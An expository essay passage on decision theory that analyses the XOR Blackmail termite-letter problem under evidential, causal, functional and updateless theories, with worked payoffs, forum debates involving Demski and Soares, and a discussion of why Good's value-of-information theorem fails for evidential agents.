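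Yudkowsky and Soares think a follower of EDT will refuse to pay only if she is already certain that she will refuse, and they don't count this in the theory's favor. If she were certain that she would pay, she could not consider refusing, and her certainty would be just as self-confirming. They cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn for the general point that an agent who follows EDT can end up doing anything, given extreme enough beliefs about her own act. For example, if she is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of the $100 bill beside it, she takes the $1. Someone would have to identify the right act for her and then convince her that she was bound to choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory that needs this kind of help can't claim to be the correct account of rational choice.

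The agent's certainty that she will refuse also has to be complete. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she is a payer, and a 10% prior chance that she has termites. After reading the letter, she is more than 99.999% sure that she has termites and will refuse. Yet if she pays, her house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, and she does what she had thought almost impossible. A predictor who could follow this reasoning would have known that she was a payer.

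Defenders of EDT usually reply that nobody is completely certain of her own act, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain at the crucial moment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a problem in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done. If a ray hits her, she needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, and she would be $900 down after the check-up. So an agent who follows EDT takes the $1, and her belief about herself stays accurate. A little uncertainty makes every conditional probability well defined, but the probability can reflect what would have caused an unexpected act rather than the merits of doing it.

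A computer program could more plausibly be certain of its own act than a homeowner could. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act the agent will not take. A program that knew its own source code well enough might therefore be able to evaluate only the act it will take. They mention making the program uncertain about what it will do as a remedy, but find this unsatisfactory.

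### The exchange under the forum post

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for artificial agents, raised the question of self-knowledge in the comments on Benya_Fallenstein's post. He tried to restate the tickle defence for the trading program, which is the agent in that post. If the argument for paying is sound, the program can follow it just as the researcher did, so it already knows that it is the type of agent that pays. When it considers refusing, it still believes that the researcher expected payment, so refusing doesn't change its estimate of the chance of a scandal. Refusing saves $100 million, so the program refuses. This contradicts the starting assumption that it pays, so the argument for paying refutes itself.

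Demski did not find this convincing. A program that considers refusing may well be considering a world in which the argument for paying failed, the researcher knew that it would fail, and the message came because there was a scandal. Whether the argument succeeds depends entirely on what the program assumes about a situation that its own code makes impossible.

In a second comment, Demski described the program in more detail. It reasons about its own source code and follows a "chicken rule", under which it does something else if it can prove what it is going to do. If its proofs are sound, the program never has to act on this rule. If it could prove that it would pay, it would refuse, and the proof's conclusion would be false, so no such proof exists. The rule therefore keeps the program from ever being certain of what it will do.

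That uncertainty defeats the tickle defence, because the program can't first establish that it is a payer and then hold the researcher's forecast fixed while it considers refusing. It knows that the forecast will be correct whether the program pays or refuses. Paying is therefore still evidence of no scandal, and refusing is evidence of a scandal, so the program pays. A rule that lets the program evaluate both acts also leaves it open to exploitation, at least if the researcher can foresee its choice.

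### A causal theory that pays as well

An agent who follows CDT needs to know what causes what, and she has to learn this somehow. Yudkowsky and Soares give their causal agent a finished causal diagram and don't discuss how she might have learned it. In that diagram the infestation comes before her act, so she refuses to pay. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that the fault lies in using conditional probabilities at all, or that reasoning about causes is enough to keep an agent safe.

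In *CDT=EDT?*, a series of posts on work begun in mid-2017, Demski considers agents that have to learn, and argues that evidential and causal decision theory coincide in the cases that should matter most. The agents use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the agent's own behaviour, and improves those probabilities the longer it runs. They face a problem many times and explore on a small share of the rounds, which means doing something they did not expect to do. The evidential agent scores an act by how things go when it takes that act, while the causal agent counts only the rounds in which it takes the act while exploring. The idea is that exploring resembles a randomised trial, so it should remove any correlation that doesn't come from the act's effects.

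Demski then gives the causal agent a version of XOR Blackmail in which a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and the researcher asks for half of what the disaster would cost. The agent learns to pay because, when it explored after getting the letter, there was a disaster every time it refused and none when it paid.

The trial fails because the researcher can foresee the exploratory choices too, and whether the letter comes depends on both the choice and the disaster. Suppose the agent is set to pay in half of 20,000 exploratory rounds and to refuse in the other half. A disaster strikes in 100 rounds of each half, so the agent's choice doesn't affect the risk. But the letter comes only in the 9,900 safe rounds of the paying half and the 100 disastrous rounds of the refusing half. The agent judges its options by the rounds in which the letter came, and in those rounds paying appears to prevent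 the disaster every time.

Demski describes the agent as following a "law of logical causality", proposed earlier in the series. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the act. Once the agent has the letter, it would infer from news of a disaster that it was going to refuse, and from news of safety that it was going to pay. The agent must therefore treat the disaster as an effect of its refusal. Demski adds, without a proof, that both agents pay a perfect predictor and refuse a fallible one. This fits what happens with ratification, where a predictor who knows only the agent's resolve cannot get a ratified payment from it.

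One could object that CDT's philosophical defenders would not accept that an agent with such a mistaken picture of causes is following CDT. Demski concedes that the two agents look like poor implementations of the theories, but still regards them as genuine forms of CDT and EDT. In any case, the result does not contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, whose causal agent starts with the right diagram. It does show that the causal agent's behavior depends largely on that diagram, and that the agent could not have learned it from experiments restricted to the rounds with a letter.

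Demski later noticed an exception, in reply to a reader who had asked why the causal agent pays. The agents can end up refusing if disasters are much rarer than exploration and the agents explore by a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes them do something else whenever they are too sure of what they will do. Suppose the rule applies above 95% certainty and disasters happen once in 10,000 rounds. An agent that would pay in 5% of rounds gets the letter in almost 5% of them because it would pay, and in fewer than one in 10,000 because of a disaster. When a letter comes, it is therefore about 99.8% sure it will pay, so the rule makes it refuse. Its rate of paying must then settle below 5%. The agent mostly keeps its money, as CDT and FDT recommend, but it refuses because it believes it is about to pay, which Demski calls a "bonkers" reason.

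## Why do causal and functional decision theory tell the agent to refuse?

Causal and functional decision theory both have the agent ask what depends on her choice. They agree that the termites do not, but disagree about whether the letter does. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, who applies CDT to the problem, and Fiona, who applies FDT. Each has a graph with arrows running from each variable to the variables it influences. The table below lists the arrows, using the fuller description in *Cheating Death in Damascus* to fill in Carl's graph.

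| Variable | Depends, for Carl, on | Depends, for Fiona, on |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | Nothing else in the graph | Nothing else in the graph |
| Letter | Termites and his disposition | Termites and her procedure's output for "letter" |
| Act | The letter and his disposition | The letter and her procedure's output for what she observes |
| Payoff | Termites and the act | Termites and the act |
| **Variable the agent sets** | The act | Her procedure's output for "letter" |

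### Carl sets the act

To evaluate paying, Carl imagines reaching into the graph, setting the act to "pay" and following the arrows forward. Only the payoff lies in that direction. The termites, the letter and his own disposition all lie behind the act, so he leaves them as they are. Let *q* be the chance he gives to termites now that he has the letter:

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(\text{pay})=q(-1{,}001{,}000)+(1-q)(-1{,}000)=-1{,}000{,}000\,q-1{,}000$$

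$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(\text{refuse})=q(-1{,}000{,}000)+(1-q)\times 0=-1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

Paying is worse than refusing by exactly $1,000, whatever *q* is. In this step, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chance of termites from before the letter, although under their formula for CDT, Carl updates on everything he has observed. The slip doesn't change the result, because *q* drops out of the comparison.

The value of *q* does depend on what Carl expected of himself. With a perfect predictor and a 10% chance of termites before the letter, his expected losses are:

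| His earlier probability of being a payer | Chance of termites, given the letter | Expected loss if he pays | Expected loss if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | 92% | $917,667 | $916,667 |
| 50% | 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | $2,121 | $1,121 |

In the first row, Carl is certain that he will refuse. A follower of EDT with that belief cannot evaluate paying, since doing so would mean dividing zero by zero. Carl can still evaluate it, because an intervention can set a variable to a value that had probability zero.

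His decision is also stable. Once he works out that he is going to refuse, he becomes sure that he has termites, but he still refuses. CDT does not always give a stable decision. In the problem where Death waits in one of two cities, growing sure that he will go to one city gives the traveller a reason to prefer the other.

Soares and Fallenstein draw a graph for the trading program, with a scandal in place of the termites. Setting the payment in this graph does not change the chance of a scandal, so paying only lowers the program's balance by $100 million.

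In its shorter form, Carl's argument is that he should keep the money because paying leaves him $1,000 worse off whether or not the house has termites. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any dominance argument is neutral between CDT and EDT, even though this one favours their own answer. The argument compares paying with refusing while holding the termites fixed, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether to hold them fixed. A follower of EDT who trusts the predictor is sure that nobody ever holds the letter, has termites and pays, so she sees no reason to let that combination count against paying.

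### Fiona sets the output of her procedure

Fiona intervenes further back, on what her decision procedure outputs when its input is "letter". The predictor forecasts that output, so her graph has an arrow from the output to the letter, but none from the output to the termites.

Fiona's theory also differs from Carl's in how it handles evidence. Carl revises his probabilities when he gets the letter. For Fiona, the letter changes which variable she sets, so she sets her procedure's output for "letter" when she would otherwise have set its output for "no letter". She does not revise the chance of termites before comparing her options, so she uses *p*, the chance from before the letter.

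Yudkowsky and Soares say that she refuses and leave the calculation to the reader. Setting the output to "pay" makes her a payer and setting it to "refuse" makes her a refuser, so with a perfect predictor the two options are worth what those policies are worth on average:

$$EU_{\text{FDT}}(\text{pay})=p(-1{,}000{,}000)+(1-p)(-1{,}000)$$

$$EU_{\text{FDT}}(\text{refuse})=p(-1{,}000{,}000)+(1-p)\times 0$$

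When *p* is 10%, these come to −$100,900 and −$100,000, so refusing is better by $900. Under FDT, Fiona chooses by these figures even after reading the letter.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a slightly different figure for a payer's expected loss. Its formula counts a loss of $1,001,000 when she has termites, as if she still paid $1,000 after the predictor had decided not to write to her. With a 10% chance of termites, her expected loss is then $101,000 instead of $100,900. Refusing is better on either figure, but the extra $1,000 hides a difference between the theories. Carl calculates that refusing saves $1,000 for certain, while Fiona calculates that it saves $1,000 only if the house is sound, because a payer with termites never gets asked for money.

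So Fiona's $900 comes entirely from cases where her house is sound. If it has termites, she loses a million dollars whichever output she picks. She still has her own dominance argument for refusing, since Yudkowsky and Soares define functional dominance as doing better in some cases and worse in none. But this argument is odd to rely on while holding the letter, because a refuser who gets a letter from a perfect predictor can infer that her house has termites.

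According to Isaacs and Levinstein, both theories divide the world into what is upstream of the choice and what is downstream, and hold the upstream part fixed. The dividing point is the act in CDT and the decision procedure in FDT. The letter is upstream of the act but downstream of the procedure. The termites are upstream of both, which is why Carl and Fiona agree.

To use FDT, someone must supply a graph that shows what depends on the decision procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out these dependencies, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The termite story avoids most of the difficulty because the rule for sending the letter specifies what the predictor responds to, and no one thinks termites respond to decision procedures.

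### What would have happened if she had paid?

Suppose that Carl and Fiona both have termites, which cost them $1,000,000 each, and that both get the letter and refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what each of them thinks would have happened if they had paid. Carl says that the letter would still have come, the termites would still have been there, and he would have lost another $1,000. Fiona says that if she had been going to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and no letter would have come. The last row of the table adds the situation that a follower of EDT considers when she evaluates paying.

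| | Letter | Termites | Predictor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Came | Yes | Right | $1,000,000 |
| Carl's alternative | Came | Yes | Wrong | $1,001,000 |
| Fiona's alternative | Did not come | Yes | Right | $1,000,000 |
| EDT's alternative | Came | No | Right | $1,000 |

In the first row, the letter came, the house has termites and the predictor never errs. Together these facts imply that the agent refuses, so anyone who imagines her paying has to suppose that one of them is false. Carl supposes that the predictor erred, Fiona that the letter never came, and the follower of EDT that the house has no termites. Much of the disagreement between the three theories is about which of these facts an agent may suppose false.

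Yudkowsky and Soares find Carl's picture of the alternative odd, since he imagines an infallible predictor failing at the very moment he chooses. Fiona's is odd too, because she imagines a world in which the letter she is looking at was never sent. They concede that both pictures contain impossibilities, and defend Fiona's by its results in other problems, such as Newcomb's, where Carl's costs him a fortune. In the termite story Carl's picture costs him nothing, because in both pictures the choice has no effect on whether there are termites, so the case gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

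### Forgetting the letter

It is unclear how Fiona can suppose that the letter never came when she has already read it. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that tries to turn the theory into a definite procedure, discusses this problem. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act is in the future, so the agent has not observed it yet. In Fiona's graph, the letter is downstream of the variable she sets, but she already knows that it came.

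The post separates two things that an intervention might do. It can cut the arrows that lead into the chosen variable, and it can make the agent forget what she has observed downstream of it. That gives four possible rules for an agent who is choosing her procedure's output. Applied to the termite letter with a perfect predictor, they give these results:

| | Remembers the letter | Forgets the letter |
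|---|---|---|
| Leaves the incoming arrows | Pays (this is EDT) | Refuses |
| Cuts the incoming arrows | Pays | Refuses |

In the bottom left cell, the agent intervenes on her procedure, as FDT's slogan recommends, but still pays. She takes the letter's arrival as given, so setting her procedure's output to "pay" implies that the house has no termites. Her procedure and the termites are correlated because both affect the letter, and she conditions on the letter. Intervening only cuts the arrows into her procedure, so it doesn't remove this correlation. FDT refuses in this problem entirely because it doesn't condition on the letter.

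### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

An agent who reasons evidentially can also refuse if she chooses her policy from the standpoint she had before the letter. Decision theorists call this updateless choice. The agent ranks policies by how good they look before she observes anything, then does what the best one prescribes for what she actually observes.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing between overall policies, and to Wei Dai, who made it one of the two main ingredients of his updateless decision theory in 2009. Christopher Meacham proposed a similar theory in 2010. Under Meacham's version, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should follow the plan she would have chosen to commit to at the start of her life, before anyone had predicted her choices.

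Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for updateless choice. Responding to each observation as an updating agent would is itself a policy, so an updateless agent can always choose it. Her expected payoff, calculated with the probabilities she starts with, is therefore never lower than the updating agent's, and is sometimes higher.

The combination with EDT comes from Demski, whose *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) defines updateless EDT as what results from asking an evidential agent to choose a policy at the very start. Before any letter comes, learning that she is a payer would tell the woman nothing about her house:

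$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{payer})=P(\text{termites}\mid\text{refuser})=p$$

Her conditional expected payoffs for the two policies are therefore the same as Fiona's, and she has calculated them without intervening on anything. Demski had considered XOR Blackmail the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT, but concludes that the problem no longer favours CDT if one wants an updateless theory anyway.

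Choosing before the letter arrives works here because the misleading correlation arrives with the letter. Demski constructs an example with robots in which the correlation is there from the start. Half of the robots value smoking at 10 units, and the other half mildly dislike it. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not, so each loses 100 units. The robots cannot introspect, so a robot can learn which kind it is only from what it does. Under EDT, a robot that likes smoking almost never smokes, because smoking would be a sign that it was on the hunter's list. Under CDT it smokes, because it is on the list either way. Choosing earlier does not help the EDT robots, because there is no useful earlier point at which they know less than they do already.

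Updateless choice also needs a set of starting probabilities. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski counts this as a drawback. CDT and EDT can work from what the agent believes now, while an updateless agent has to know what she believed, or should have believed, before she learned anything. The drawback is small for the termite letter, because refusing is better on any starting probabilities that leave some chance of a sound house. The woman doesn't have to remember whether she thought termites were 5% likely or 50%.

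*Operationalizing FDT* describes a version in which the cost is harder to avoid. Early in life, before you have heard of updateless choice, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. You must decide whether to burn the money, which has no effect on when you die. You can set aside a letter by reasoning from what you believed before it arrived, but to set aside a proof, you would have to assign probabilities as though the mathematics were still in doubt, and it is unclear what those probabilities should be. Someone who accepts FDT's graphs can at least point out that no arrow runs from burning the money to dying.

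### Soares's four worlds

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the exchange with the anonymous reader of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares gives another explanation of why a woman with the letter should reason as if it might not have come. The exchange's title summarizes his explanation.

The four worlds to consider are letter and termites (LT), no letter and termites (NT), letter and no termites (LN), and neither (NN). Because the predictor is accurate, only LT and NN can occur if the woman would refuse, and only LN and NT can occur if she would pay. She can't choose whether there are termites, but Soares claims that she can choose which pair is consistent and which is contradictory. Soares describes her choice as whether to spend $1,000 to make the letter arrive only when her house is free of termites.

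The correspondent found it fishy that an agent could bring about a contradiction. Soares answers that every decision works this way. A deterministic program with several acts available will take only one of them, so a complete enough description of the program already rules out the rest. Programmers rely on this when they write tax software so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the machine ends in a completed tax return.

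In the termite story, the contradiction would arise in LN, where the woman has the letter and no termites. Suppose the predictor knows the house is sound and is deciding whether to write. It has to work out what she would do in LN. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, and an honest predictor cannot send it. Soares says of forcing the contradiction that it "never works, but it always would've worked". Her readiness to refuse in LN prevents LN from happening.

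Game theorists reason in a similar way. In a footnote to the exchange, MIRI credits Levinstein with a comparison to backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move. Game theorists using this method ask what a player would do late in the game, even if rational players would never get that far, because the answer determines what everyone does earlier.

### Best at the start, or best with the letter in hand?

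The correspondent agreed that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but still had an objection about what to do after receiving the letter. Unless the predictor has erred, an agent who has the letter must have termites if she refuses and must not if she pays. It therefore looks as if she can change whether she now has termites by paying, in which case the best strategy given the letter would be to pay.

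Soares rejected that last step, because refusing is best even with the letter in hand. Paying has no effect on the termites, so a woman who pays is "basically just burning $1000". Soares said that she should, like Fiona, compare what each output would cost her across all the worlds, with and without termites, and pointed out that a woman who reasons this way is not updating on the letter.

The point about burning money correctly answers the correspondent, who had inferred that paying changes the state of the house. In the story it doesn't. But the objection doesn't need that inference. Given the letter, the conditional expected payoff of paying is still $999,000 higher than that of refusing. A follower of EDT who uses "best" to mean the act with the highest conditional expected payoff can agree with everything Soares says about causes and still pay. Calling her payment a waste already assumes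 that acts should be judged by what depends on them.

Carl makes that assumption too, and he updates on the letter like anyone else. So a reader can reject FDT and still accept that the woman would be wasting her money.

The recommended train of thought assumes more. It has the woman give weight to the possibility that her house is sound even after the letter has come, when she knows that it isn't if she is sure she will refuse. The correspondent had already granted that refusing is best by the probabilities she started with, but doubted that those probabilities should still govern her choice. Repeating the calculation does not remove that doubt. The correspondent could have objected that Soares was taking the point in dispute for granted. Soares had made much the same complaint earlier in the exchange, about the Death problem, objecting that the correspondent's talk of the traveller's "best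 response" assumed CDT's disputed way of imagining alternatives.

The correspondent later put the doubt more generally, saying that FDT may be best beforehand, but someone who cares about how her own life goes from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned, as CDT recommends. Soares replied that anyone who can commit in advance should commit now to following FDT in future problems, and that people can act as they would have committed to act. The termite letter doesn't test this reply, because a woman who switches from FDT to CDT after the letter arrives will still refuse.

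*Coherent Care* argues against reconciling the two sides by saying that "Which policy is best?" and "Which act is best now?" are different questions with different answers. It attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and a similar one to the philosopher William MacAskill. Demski thinks a decision problem is something one can put a decision procedure into, to see what happens and how well things turn out, and not only a set of beliefs and a list of available acts. The procedure may be used more than once, and in the termite problem it is used twice whenever the letter comes, first in the predictor's forecast and then in the woman's own deliberation. If one judges procedures by their average results in such a problem, there is only one question, and the answer is to refuse.

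Demski also argues from the nature of an agent, whose many decisions normally serve a common purpose. Good advice should not make those decisions conflict, but EDT's advice does this to the woman in the termite story. The day before the letter comes, she hopes she will refuse to pay, yet the day after it comes she pays, although her preferences about money and houses have not changed.

Critics of FDT deny that average results are the right test. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 post, argues that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that this was an attempt to win by definition. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is driven by the opposing standard, which judges how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. By that measure the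 woman should refuse, since refusing leaves her with the better pair of the four worlds. A reader who rejects the measure can still refuse for Carl's reason, by taking the letter as given and considering only what the $1,000 would buy.

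## Why does reading the letter lower the expected payoff?

An agent who follows EDT does worse on average if she reads the predictor's letter than if she throws it away unopened. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who responds to it in the best way. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the idea in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that L. J. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954.

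### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one act from a list. She can choose now, or she can make a free observation first and choose afterwards. If she chooses now, the best she can do is to take the single act with the highest average payoff over the possible states *s*:

$$V_{\text{now}}=\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If she looks first, she can take a different act after each possible observation *o*:

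$$V_{\text{look}}=\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)$$

According to Good's theorem, the second number is never smaller than the first. The difference between them is the value of the information.

To prove it, let *a*\* be the act she would choose now. That act is still on the list after she has looked, so whatever she observes, the best act is at least as good as *a*\*:

$$\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a^*,s)$$

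Multiplying both sides by *P*(*o*) and adding up over all the observations turns the left side into the payoff of looking first. On the right, *P*(*o*) times *P*(*s* | *o*) is the probability that *s* and *o* occur together, and adding these up over the observations gives *P*(*s*). So the right side becomes the payoff of choosing now, which completes the proof.

In words, the average of the best payoffs is at least as great as the best average payoff of one fixed act. (Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through the same proof but accidentally reverses this inequality in the last sentence.)

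Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government wants to maximize its citizens' total net income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each State the regime that works best there. Choosing State by State can't give a lower total, because the government could always give every State the same regime. In this analogy, the citizens are the ways the world might be, the States are the observations, and the tax regimes are the acts.

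Their example with money is a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum, which makes a profit of $1 if he wins. Before betting, you can listen to a tipster for free. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and you think Red Rum has a 70% chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 20% chance otherwise. Without the tip, his chance is 45% and the bet loses 10 cents on average, so you don't bet and make nothing. With the tip, you bet only when the forecast is a win. That happens half the time, and those bets make 40 cents on average, so the tip is worth 20 cents.

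You still lose your dollar in three out of ten of the bets the tip leads you to make, and the theorem guarantees a gain only on average. If Red Rum's chance of winning were below 50% after either forecast, you would never bet, with or without the tipster, so the tip would be worth nothing. Skyrms notes that the gain is strictly positive only if different observations could lead to different acts.

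### What the letter is worth

A woman who throws her post away unopened never pays the predictor. The predictor foresees this and writes to her only if she has termites, but the letter goes into the bin and she loses *pL* on average, where *p* is the chance of termites and *L* is the damage. If she follows EDT and reads her post, she is a payer and loses *pL* + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *c* is the payment. So for her:

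$$\text{value of the letter}=-(1-p)\,c$$

A refuser keeps her money whether or not she reads the letter, so to her it is worth exactly zero.

| Who reads | Chance of the bad event | Expected loss if unread | Expected loss if read | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 10% | $100,000 | $100,900 | −$900 |
| Follower of EDT | 50% | $500,000 | $500,500 | −$500 |
| Follower of CDT or FDT | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
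| Trading program that follows EDT | 0.4% | $0.6 million | $100.2 million | −$99.6 million |

Reading the letter lowers the expected payoff only for agents who would pay after reading it. It costs them $900 on average and costs other agents nothing.

The conflict with Good's theorem also depends on what counts as the best response to the letter. Here it is the act with the highest conditional expected payoff, which is paying. A follower of CDT would object that paying is a bad response. If that is right, the woman has misused the information, and the case does not conflict with Good's theorem.

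If termites are fairly rare, the letter does her more harm when the predictor is more accurate, so the harm doesn't come from the letter being poor evidence. If the predictor is too inaccurate for EDT to recommend paying, the letter does her no harm. With a 10% chance of termites, the letter costs her about $501 on average if the predictor is just accurate enough to make her pay, and $900 if it is always right.

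If the predictor is perfect and she knows it is at work, she can tell from the post whether she has termites under either policy. An empty letterbox is as informative as a letter, since a payer can infer from it that she has termites and a refuser that she has none. Even if the predictor makes mistakes, payers and refusers learn the same amount from the post, provided that the predictor is equally accurate about both, but payers also lose $1,000 whenever the letter comes.

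### Premises that the letter satisfies

Good's proof is valid, so one of its premises must be false in the termite story. Most of the premises that philosophers have questioned are true there.

Looking has to be free, and it must not change anything that matters to the payoff. Schwarz gives the example of a crime novel, which you enjoy less if you already know who the villain is. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Reading the letter meets both conditions, because it costs nothing and has no effect on termites.

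The agent must also expect to update her probabilities correctly and then choose the act she considers best. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner would be wise to avoid observing anything. The woman with the letter meets the condition, because she can foresee that she will reason exactly as EDT says she should.

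Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's description of an observation also assumes that the things the woman might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and she can tell which. They describe a clock with a single hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, which a glance can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53, which overlaps with the 52, 53 or 54 you would have learned if it had been at 53. Good's proof does not cover overlapping observations. The premise holds in XOR Blackmail, though, because the woman can tell whether a letter has come, and "letter" and "no letter" don't overlap.

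Ahmed and Salow also discuss a premise called Independence, an axiom about preferences that they take from Savage. Roughly, if you prefer one lottery ticket to another, you should also prefer a bet with the first ticket as its prize to an otherwise identical bet with the second. The name is misleading here because the axiom has nothing to do with whether observations are independent of acts.

Many people break this axiom. They prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Ahmed and Salow show that someone with these preferences can have a reason to turn down free information. But the woman in the termite story doesn't have these preferences, because she maximises her expected payoff in dollars.

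### One probability for every policy

Good's proof assumes that a single probability function *P* applies whether or not the agent looks and whatever she is going to do. This premise fails here, but it is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Skyrms points out that the proof belongs to Savage's version of decision theory, in which the probability of a state does not vary with the act, and that the proof fails for EDT.

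Schwarz criticises the formula for the payoff of looking first, calling it a "hand-wavy shortcut". The trouble shows up as soon as one tries to use it on the termite letter. Suppose the chance of termites is 10% and the woman is almost certain that she will leave her post unopened. By her current probabilities, the chance of a letter is then 10%. If a letter comes, the best act is to pay, which goes with a loss of $1,000. If no letter comes, her house is almost certainly sound and she loses nothing. The formula gives:

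$$V_{\text{look}}\approx 0.1\times(-1{,}000)+0.9\times 0=-100$$

Reading the letter lowers her expected payoff by $900, though it appears to be worth $99,900 because she expects to lose $100,000 if she doesn't look. The $99,900 figure is wrong because its calculation assumes she won't pay when estimating the probability of a letter, then assumes she will pay when working out what a letter implies.

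### Letting the observation depend on the act

In *VOI is Only Nonnegative When Information is Uncorrelated With Future Action* (Alignment Forum, 31 August 2018), Diffractor tries to say exactly where the proof goes wrong. VOI stands for "value of information". The post lists XOR Blackmail among the problems that break the theorem.

Diffractor first replaces *P*(*s*) with *P*(*s* | *a*), so that the state can be correlated with the act, as it is in Newcomb's problem. The proof still works provided the chance of each observation doesn't depend on what the agent does. For instance, free news about the weather cannot lower the expected payoff of someone facing Newcomb's problem.

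Diffractor next drops that proviso and introduces a function that takes the probabilities of the agent's future acts and returns the probabilities of her observations. Her policy takes what she observes and returns what she does. This makes the problem circular, because the chance of a letter depends on what she will do, which depends on whether a letter comes. Diffractor uses a fixed-point theorem to show that every policy has at least one consistent solution, a set of observation probabilities that stays the same when the policy converts it to act probabilities and the function converts those back.

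In the termite story, one can work this function out from the rule for sending the letter. Let the chance of termites be 10% and let *y* be the overall chance that the woman ends up paying. With a perfect predictor, she pays only if she is a payer and her house is sound, so the chance that she is a payer is *y*/0.9. Letters go to payers with sound houses and to refusers with termites:

$$P(\text{letter})=y+0.1\left(1-\frac{y}{0.9}\right)=0.1+\frac{8}{9}\,y$$

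If she pays whenever a letter comes, *y* equals the chance of a letter. A value of 50% is not consistent, because the formula then returns about 54%. The only value the formula returns unchanged is 90%, the chance that her house is sound. If she never pays, *y* is zero and the chance of a letter is 10%.

Diffractor then compares an agent who picks the best act after each observation with one who sticks to a fixed act. According to the post, the first agent does at least as well given any observation, but choosing this way may make the good observations rarer. This is true of another of the post's examples, in which a driver will take a traveller stranded in the desert to town only if he foresees that she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, she is better off keeping her money, but if she would keep it, she is much less likely to get there.

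### A letter that is equally likely either way

If that diagnosis were right for XOR Blackmail, the harm should disappear when the woman's policy has no effect on the chance of a letter. One can test this by setting the chance of termites to 50%. The formula for the chance of a letter becomes:

$$P(\text{letter})=y+0.5\left(1-\frac{y}{0.5}\right)=0.5$$

The result does not depend on *y*. Payers and refusers both get a letter exactly half the time, so the letter is uncorrelated with whether she would pay. Reading it still costs a follower of EDT $500 on average.

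| | Letter (50%) | No letter (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$500,500 |
| Refuser | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$500,000 |

The payer does better than the refuser given only one of the two observations. She is $999,000 better off if a letter comes, but $1,000,000 worse off if none comes, because no letter means that a payer has termites and a refuser doesn't.

The proof doesn't account for this because it uses the best result for each observation separately. The best result with a letter is a loss of $1,000, and the best result without one is no loss. Their average is a loss of $500, far better than either row of the table. The woman could achieve that average only by being a payer whenever a letter comes and a refuser whenever one doesn't. She can't be both, because whether the absence of a letter indicates termites depends on what she would have done if one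 had come.

A premise that does rule out the termite letter is that the facts and the observations have the same joint distribution under every policy:

$$P(s,o\mid\text{policy})=P(s,o)$$

If this holds, the probabilities on the two sides of Good's inequality really are the same, and the proof goes through. It is not enough for the facts and the observations each to be independent of the policy. When the chance of termites is 50%, both of them are, but the combinations still change:

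| | Termites, letter | Termites, no letter | Sound house, letter | Sound house, no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuser | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a change of tax regime that makes people move to another State. At 50%, each State keeps the same number of residents, but the rich and the poor change places. If a government studied each State's current residents and introduced the regime that suited them, those residents would leave.

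The premise is stricter than it needs to be, because free information can be harmless even when the premise fails. It fails in Newcomb's problem, for example, but learning the weather for free does no harm there. An agent who refuses to pay also loses nothing by reading the termite letter, even though the letter violates the premise.

Ahmed and Salow come close to stating it when they set out Good's theorem. They require that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. The termite letter meets this requirement as literally stated, since opening an envelope does nothing to the house. But their formal model excludes the letter, because each possible world in the model settles every relevant fact, including what the agent will observe, and has one fixed probability whatever her policy is.

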